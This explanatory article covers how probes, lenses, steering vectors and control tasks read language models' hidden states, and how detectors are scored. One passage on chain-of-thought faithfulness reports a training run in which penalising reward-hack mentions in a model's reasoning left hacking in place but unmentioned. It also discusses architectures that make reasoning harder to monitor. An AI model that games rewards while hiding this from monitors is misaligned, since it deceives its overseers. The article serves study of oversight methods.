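# How probes, perturbations and crafted inputs reveal the internal states of language models

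## What a language model's internal state is and why its answers do not reveal all of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. An activation is the list of intermediate numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The model's hidden state is the information its activations carry, whether or not that information reaches the output. To investigate what the hidden state contains, interpretability researchers train classifiers on activations, translate activations into words, alter them to see whether the output changes, and write inputs that bring out information missing from the model's ordinary answers. Safety auditors use these methods because an answer can omit or misstate the information that went into it.

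### From text to one token

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Each position in the sentence therefore starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes little more than which token is there.

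The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the usual way of picturing this: each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. A layer makes two additions. In the attention step, several "heads" compare the vector at the current position with those at the same and earlier positions, turn the matches into weights that sum to one, and add a weighted mixture of what they find. In the feed-forward step, the model works on one position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. With x for the vector that enters a layer, and leaving out a rescaling before each step:

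x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Each position in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model predicts the next token from there. Gaperon, the model in that paper, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

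After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A sampling procedure picks one token, here most likely "8", and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next token.

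Much of interpretability relies on the fact that each layer only adds to the vector it receives. Ferrando and colleagues show that each logit is a sum of contributions from every attention head, every feed-forward block and the original embedding. A researcher can split the vector into parts, or add something to it, and trace the effect on the output.

### What the token leaves out

Gaperon produces a vector of 4,096 numbers after each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 numbers for every token position, but the reader sees only a single token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar gap in bits. A token carries about 15 bits, while one vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures are capacities, and the ratio does not show how much of that capacity a model uses. The vectors at neighbouring layers also overlap heavily, so the 131,072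 numbers are partly redundant.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how sampling a single word discards any plausible next steps, or doubt about which was right, that the final vector represented. None of this discarded information reaches a person reading the text, but the model keeps access to some of it, because attention heads at later positions can still read the intermediate-layer vectors from earlier positions.

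Some information never reaches the final vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, used a lens, a method that maps an intermediate activation to a ranked list of vocabulary words. On the sentence about webs, the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, though the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. By the final layers, "edly", the token the model was about to write, had replaced it.

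### Why the written reasoning is not a full record either

Many models now write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and this text may reveal some of what the answer leaves out. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model has a limited number of layers per token, so it cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. Instead, it writes down an intermediate result and takes that back in as input. Long calculations therefore tend to leave a trace in the text.

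A model can do a short calculation without writing out the steps. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 directly. Within that single pass, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, and then 49, reaching the top of its ranking at successively later layers.

The chain of thought is also an output, and training shapes it. Anthropic tested how faithful such reasoning is in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), and a later accident at Google showed that training can make it less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacks was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that score well with the grader without doing the task as intended. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),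 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while the traits of solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But someone who relied on the reasoning to detect hacks would have missed one in nine at the beginning and more than one in three by the end.

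Some designs let a model do part of its reasoning without text. Coconut, the method that *The Weight of Silence* examines, feeds the final vector back in as the next input without converting it to a token. In September 2026 Hashim discussed a press report that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The architecture reportedly uses "recurrent depth", in which a vector goes through the same layers repeatedly before it yields a token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Auditors have to rely more on other evidence when less of a model's reasoning passes through text.

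### Reading activations, changing them, and crafting inputs

One family of methods reads the activations without changing the model's computation. Its simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its entries, w·h + b, where the weights w and the offset b are learned from labelled examples. A researcher using a probe has to choose the concept in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with starting from the network, breaking it into parts and asking what each part does. Single entries of an activation make poor parts, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary, and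 researchers then try to name each feature from the texts on which it becomes active. Activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activation in sentences, also belong to this family, as do lenses.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations. A steering vector v is a direction that represents a concept. Adding it to the residual stream, h + αv, pushes the model towards the concept if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. Ablation removes the direction from the activation, and a swap replaces one concept's share of the activation with another's. If the output changes as expected for that concept, that is evidence that the model was relying on it. A change of this specific kind is stronger evidence than just any change, because a large enough push will disturb almost any model.

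The remaining methods work by varying the input text, and some need no access to activations. Ferrando and colleagues describe the basic form, in which the researcher deletes a token from the prompt and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. More elaborate inputs put the model in a situation where its reply depends on something it has not stated. However, a question can create the state it was meant to uncover. The Claude researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage, once asking when the events took place and once asking only for the next word. In the first case, the word "past" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. In the second, "past" never appeared, although the model chose the right tense.

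### Present, decodable, used, reportable

Results from all these methods can lead to claims of very different strength, which are easy to confuse. The spider example helps distinguish them.

Saying that the information is *present* means that the activations differ depending on whether the prompt implies a spider or, for instance, an ant, so some function could in principle tell the two apart. This is a weak claim because the prompt itself determines which animal it is. Any vector that preserves enough of the prompt therefore contains "spider" in this sense, even if the model never infers the animal.

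The information is *decodable* by a particular method if that method recovers it, as the lens did when it listed "spider". If one probe fails, a different one may still recover the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so the model may not act on what a successful probe picks up.

Testing whether the model *uses* the information requires an intervention. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer the top one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might have had some of "8" mixed into it, in which case the swap would have replaced the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, and found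 that swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This is consistent with a model that first identifies the animal and then determines the number of legs.

*Reportable* means that the model can put the information into words when asked, and that the hidden state produces those words. Asking "which animal did you have in mind?" would prove little, since the model could work out "spider" again from the prompt. A better test uses a concept that is not in the text. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for a concept such as "lightning", and asked what it detected. It named the concept in most trials.

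Other cases in the same study show that a model can use a decodable label for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model passages in an unstated language, including one in Spanish, and the lens picked out the language's name about equally often whatever the task. Changing this label from "Spanish" to "French" made the model call the passage French, and when it had to name a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When the task was to continue the passage, the same change had no effect, and the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

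A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some measure of line length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the number of characters, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. So failing to find information in the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

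### Scoring a detector

Decodability comes in degrees, and most studies of probes report it as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold for raising an alarm moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose a probe for "spider" gives these made-up scores to six prompts:

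| Animal the prompt implies | Probe score | Non-spider prompts with a lower score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| spider | 0.9 | 3 |
| spider | 0.7 | 3 |
| ant | 0.6 | – |
| spider | 0.4 | 2 |
| horse | 0.3 | – |
| crab | 0.1 | – |

Pairing each of the three spider prompts with each of the three others gives nine pairs. The spider prompt has the higher score in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

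AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone running a monitor has to pick one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of true cases caught when the threshold is set to keep false alarms within that rate. If no false alarms are allowed, the threshold must be above 0.6, and the probe catches two of the three spiders. Catching the third means lowering the threshold to 0.4, which also flags the ant and raises the false-positive rate to one in three.

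AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can differ widely. If two of 100 negative cases score above all 100 positives and the other 98 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.98. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero, because any threshold low enough to catch a positive also flags those two negatives, a false-positive rate of 2%. Even a 1% rate can be too high in practice, since it means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

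## Classifiers trained on activations

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations that a frozen model computes on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Probes can recover grammar, emotion, the truth of a statement and the answer a model is about to give. The most contested results concern questions of fact, where a probe often identifies the right answer more reliably than the model itself.

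### How to build a probe

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) used classifiers to find out which layers of a model represent the emotion in a text. They ran texts, each labelled with one of six emotions, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and saved the activation at the last token after every layer. They then trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations to predict the emotion, and tested it on other texts. On the Crowd-eVent dataset, accuracy rose from 0.36 at the first layer to 0.71 at the tenth and barely changed after that.

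The wording around the text also affected the results. On a dataset of tweets, last-layer accuracy was 0.54 with no instruction, 0.79 with an instruction to identify the emotion, and only 0.56 with a longer version of that instruction. A probe's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a low score may only mean that the prompt did not lead the model to compute the property.

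Maheswaran and Desarkar used the activation at the last token, the only token with access to the whole text. In a long text, though, the evidence may be at one token in the middle, and the last token's activation may hold little of it. A researcher can then pool over tokens, either by averaging their activations or by scoring each token and keeping the highest score. Averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens. Taking the maximum produces more false alarms on longer texts, because each extra token could score high by chance.

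For an activation h, a logistic probe turns the weighted sum w·h + b into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To fit w and b, the researcher minimises a loss over N training examples, where the label y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. A positive example adds 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Regularisation matters because activation vectors are so long. With 4,096 weights and 2,000 examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The researcher has to check accuracy on held-out examples to find out whether the probe has learned anything general.

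Some overlaps between training and test data are easy to miss. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise correct answers to factual questions, including who is married to whom. They removed repeated questions. They also removed any training question about a person who was the answer to a test question, or whose answer was the person a test question asked about, since both questions would concern the same marriage. They used a third set of questions to choose which layer to probe. Choosing the best of about 30 layers on the test set would have inflated the score.

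A made-up example with activations of only two entries shows what the fitting does:

| Activation | Statement | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | true | −2 | +1 |
| (3, 4) | true | +2 | +1 |
| (5, 6) | true | +6 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | false | −6 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | false | −2 | −1 |
| (5, 4) | false | +2 | −1 |

A difference-of-means classifier needs no fitting. The true statements average (3, 4) and the false ones (3, 2), so the direction from false to true is (0, 2). With the threshold halfway between the averages, the score is (0, 2)·h − 6. The classifier gets two of the six statements wrong because the second entry depends on truth but also varies with the first entry, which is unrelated to truth.

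A logistic probe can correct for this. With weights (−1, 1) and b = 0, it subtracts the first entry from the second and classifies all six statements correctly, giving each correct label a probability of 0.73. Doubling the weights would raise that probability to 0.88. Without regularisation, the loss would keep falling as the weights grew, so the weights would never converge.

The logistic probe is the better detector here, but half of its weight is on an entry that carries no information about truth by itself. The difference-of-means direction is easier to interpret because it is the average change from false to true, which also makes it a natural choice for a steering vector. Increasing the penalty λ moves the logistic weights towards the difference-of-means direction.

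A multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes several weighted sums of the activation, sets the negative ones to zero and takes a weighted sum of the rest. The zeroing step makes it nonlinear, so it can detect properties that no linear probe can, such as whether two entries have opposite signs. It might also compute a property that the model never computed, so its success is weaker evidence about the model than a linear probe's success.

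An attention probe learns how to pool activations across tokens, using a vector q in addition to w. Each token t gets a weight aₜ proportional to e^(q·hₜ), with the weights summing to one. The score for the whole text is Σ aₜ(w·hₜ) + b. If the signal usually appears at one kind of token, training can put most of the weight on those tokens.

### Probing for grammar

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks. Language researchers then used them to find out what models represent about grammar. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara illustrate this with the sentence "The cat that chased the dogs is sleeping". A probe for agreement has to detect from the activations that the subject is singular, even though the plural noun "dogs"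 is closer to the verb.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested whether a language model's activations encode whole syntax trees. They learned a matrix B for which the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between the activations of two words approximates the number of branches between those words in the tree. This linear map was enough to recover much of a sentence's syntactic structure.

Most of this work used early models such as BERT and GPT-2. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer approach in six languages on 25 models, ranging from those two to Llama 3.1. They used the activation at a word's last token to predict its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense.

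Linear probes recovered inflection with 90–100% accuracy at every layer in most languages, and with 85–92% in Turkish. Accuracy for lemmas was 80–100% in the first layers and fell with depth, from 95% to 25% in Turkish. Old and new models showed the same pattern. A plausible reason for the decline is that most of these models use their later layers to predict the next word and no longer need the exact identity of the current one there.

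The lemma result is less reliable than the one for inflection. The data has thousands of lemmas, and accuracy was about as high with an arbitrary label for each word, so the probes were probably memorising individual words. The paper also contradicts itself on whether deeper layers keep the lemma in a nonlinear form. One passage reports higher accuracy for MLPs than for linear probes, while another reports that linear probes are ahead by 20 to 50 points.

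### Probing for true and false answers

The first truthfulness probes for large language models date from the early 2020s. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* in 2023, and in the same year Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark described a linear structure that separates true from false statements. Both teams used the kind of training data that pairs correct answers with invented wrong ones, which Gekhman and colleagues consider risky. A model usually assigns an invented answer a low probability, so the probe may learn to separate likely from unlikely text rather than true from false.

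Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used the models' own mistakes instead. They had versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B freely answer questions from ten datasets, marked each answer as right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict which it was. Earlier studies had mostly probed the end of the question or the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues probed the token that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".

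For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the AUROCs on trivia questions, on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and on mathematics were:

| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
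| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On trivia and mathematics, moving a badly placed probe to the answer token improved results more than switching from logits to the badly placed probe. On Winobias, most of the gain came from switching from logits to a probe, even a badly placed one. The probe's lead on trivia was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the probe scored 0.83 and the best logit method scored 0.79.

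These probes did not generalise well. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC usually stayed above 0.5, but the logits alone did about as well in most cases. The scores are therefore weak evidence for a general representation of truth. The probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

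They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose only slightly on questions that the model mostly got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model gave the right answer only occasionally or spread its answers widely. On these questions, the activations distinguished right from wrong answers much better than the frequency of the answers did.

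### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Recognising a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one, since general uncertainty about the topic may be enough. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method S, as

K = share of pairs (correct answer a, wrong answer ã) with S(a) > S(ã)

K is close to an AUROC computed within one question. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external one.

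The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as a book's author or a product's manufacturer. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked.

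The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer from the model itself. The model had answered every question correctly at first. If the wrong answers had come mostly from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar topics.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were:

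| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. But it scores every answer below 0.5, so a yes-or-no detector with that threshold would have rejected all six. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples.

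The probe had the highest K for every model and question type, on average 40% higher than the K of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never generated the reference answer. The figure was 7.2% when the sample also had to contain no correct answer in any wording.

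Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the pool raised it further, to 32.0%. So for many questions, the obstacle was that the model's samples did not include the right answer.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The second probe is more accurate, often above 90%. Both signals are in the activations, and on some questions they point to different options.

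### Probing a model while it reasons

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations reveal which of these answers are correct. They split each chain of thought into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each chunk, and trained a probe on the last-layer activation at the end of each chunk. The probe could be an MLP, but a linear probe often did just as well.

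For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were fairly well calibrated, meaning about 70% of the answers they scored at 0.7 were correct. Across six models and four datasets, the average gap between score and accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material. A probe trained on the MATH dataset had an average gap of 0.28 on harder competition problems.

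Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. They infer that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but does not use this information efficiently to decide when to stop.

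Other studies probe for the model's final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares a probe with a monitor that reads the chain of thought and reports whether the text has indicated an answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe found the answer well before the monitor could. The paper measures "performative" reasoning by how differently the two accuracies rise as the text gets longer. For DeepSeek's R1, this measure was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. On the harder questions, the probe's accuracy grew along with the written reasoning, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

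Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could in some cases decode a model's choice of whether to call an external tool before the first reasoning token. When they steered the activations along the direction of the decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After a flip, the chain of thought often gave reasons for the new choice rather than against it. The early signal therefore influenced the decision, at least where steering worked well.

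*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite timing for a model trained to decide when to act and when to abstain. A classifier that used only the text predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored only 0.64 to 0.68, while a probe at the end scored 0.976. The final probe is the least informative about whether the decision or the reasoning came first, because by then the activations can contain information copied from the written explanation. Whether a model decides before it reasons seems to depend on the task and its difficulty, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

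### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

The most striking explanation is that the model has the right answer and withholds it. If so, the probe should be confident in the right answer while the model is confident in a wrong one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. The pattern was rare on a set of yes-or-no questions and on a science exam. It was more common on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, but the probe also made more errors there. The pattern does not establish an intent to deceive, and the paper does not claim that it does.

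The probe and the model disagreed mostly when one or both were unsure, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe's were right 71.0% of the time. A model can score this low if it rates almost every claim as more likely true than false, even if it gives true claims somewhat higher probabilities than false ones. A probe trained on labelled examples can correct for this bias. On the science exam, a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, against 84.1% for the model alone and 88.6% for the probe alone, so the model's answers contained information that the probe missed.

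Poor prompting can also make knowledge look hidden. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought that better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimise their prompts either. Their definition of hidden knowledge also requires beating every external score, but they could only try three.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show how much context matters without using activations. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of the facts. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the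 facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. The right prompt may therefore be enough to retrieve some information that seems accessible only through activations.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses an even smaller hint, the first token of the answer, and compares it with the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability. *Reasoning Theater* supports the same point by forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning. On MMLU, this recovered the final answer early, much as the probe did.

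A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may also be detecting how hard the question is, which requires no access to the model's knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own activations. The three models were right or wrong on the same questions 75–80% of the time, so a signal about one model's success largely predicted another's.

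On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This is evidence that the activations contain some private information about what that model can recall, though much less than the raw probe scores suggest. The experiment covers probes at the end of the question. It does not explain how a probe can rank several answers to one question, since the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

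Finally, the probe has had training that the prompted model has not, so Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's own answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on the science exam and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the yes-or-no questions.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe cannot have learned the facts from its training data, because they had removed the overlaps. It may still have learned from that data how to judge answers to this kind of question, which the prompts had to explain in a sentence or two. Fine-tuning the three models on the same 2,000 questions and measuring P(True) again would show how much of the 40% gap remains.

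## What a high probe score does and does not prove

A high probe score shows that a certain kind of classifier, trained on certain examples, can predict a label from a model's activations. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model represents the labelled property. That does not follow if the probe has memorised the labels, if it could have done as well from the text alone, or if the label coincides with some other property in the data.

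### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the test with arbitrary word labels that Li and Subramani later used. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that if activations preserve which word is at each position, a large enough probe trained on enough examples can learn any labelling of the words, including a meaningless one.

Their control task is such a labelling. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. The language model has never seen these tags, so a probe should be able to predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

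selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
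| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP can also learn nearly all of the meaningless ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not prevent this. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made the MLP less able to learn the meaningless tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones.

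Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information about grammar. Accuracy alone would suggest that training taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech, because a probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, but that probe's selectivity was only 20.6.

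A control should target the most likely shortcut in the data. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which states from a chain of thought recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

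Control tasks can mislead when the probe includes a pretrained model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested one such probe, which scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The pretrained model can help the probe learn random tags, so the control score no longer measures the probe's capacity alone.

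High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's high score, but a probe can be just as selective when it detects a different property that correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore overstates the case when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the labelled property.

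### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave both high accuracy and high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that needs no such search. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The stronger the relation between activations and labels, the shorter the message can be.

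In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so the first block costs the full price. After each block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

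L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where pᵢ comes from the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and ten are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.9. The first ten cost 10 bits and the other 90 cost 0.15 bits each, about 24 bits in all. A probe that needs 50 labels to become equally good costs about 58 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but the longer code records that one of them needed more examples.

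Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, with a larger MLP:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo's word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. A word vector identifies its word very well, so the probe can eventually memorise the random tags, but it needs many examples. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of the two layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

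The other version includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes hidden units that don't reduce the total. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units when the probe predicted real tags from ELMo's first layer, and 272 and 260 when it predicted random ones. The two versions gave similar code lengths, which suggests that the number of examples and the size of probe needed both reflect how regular the relation between the representations and the tags is.

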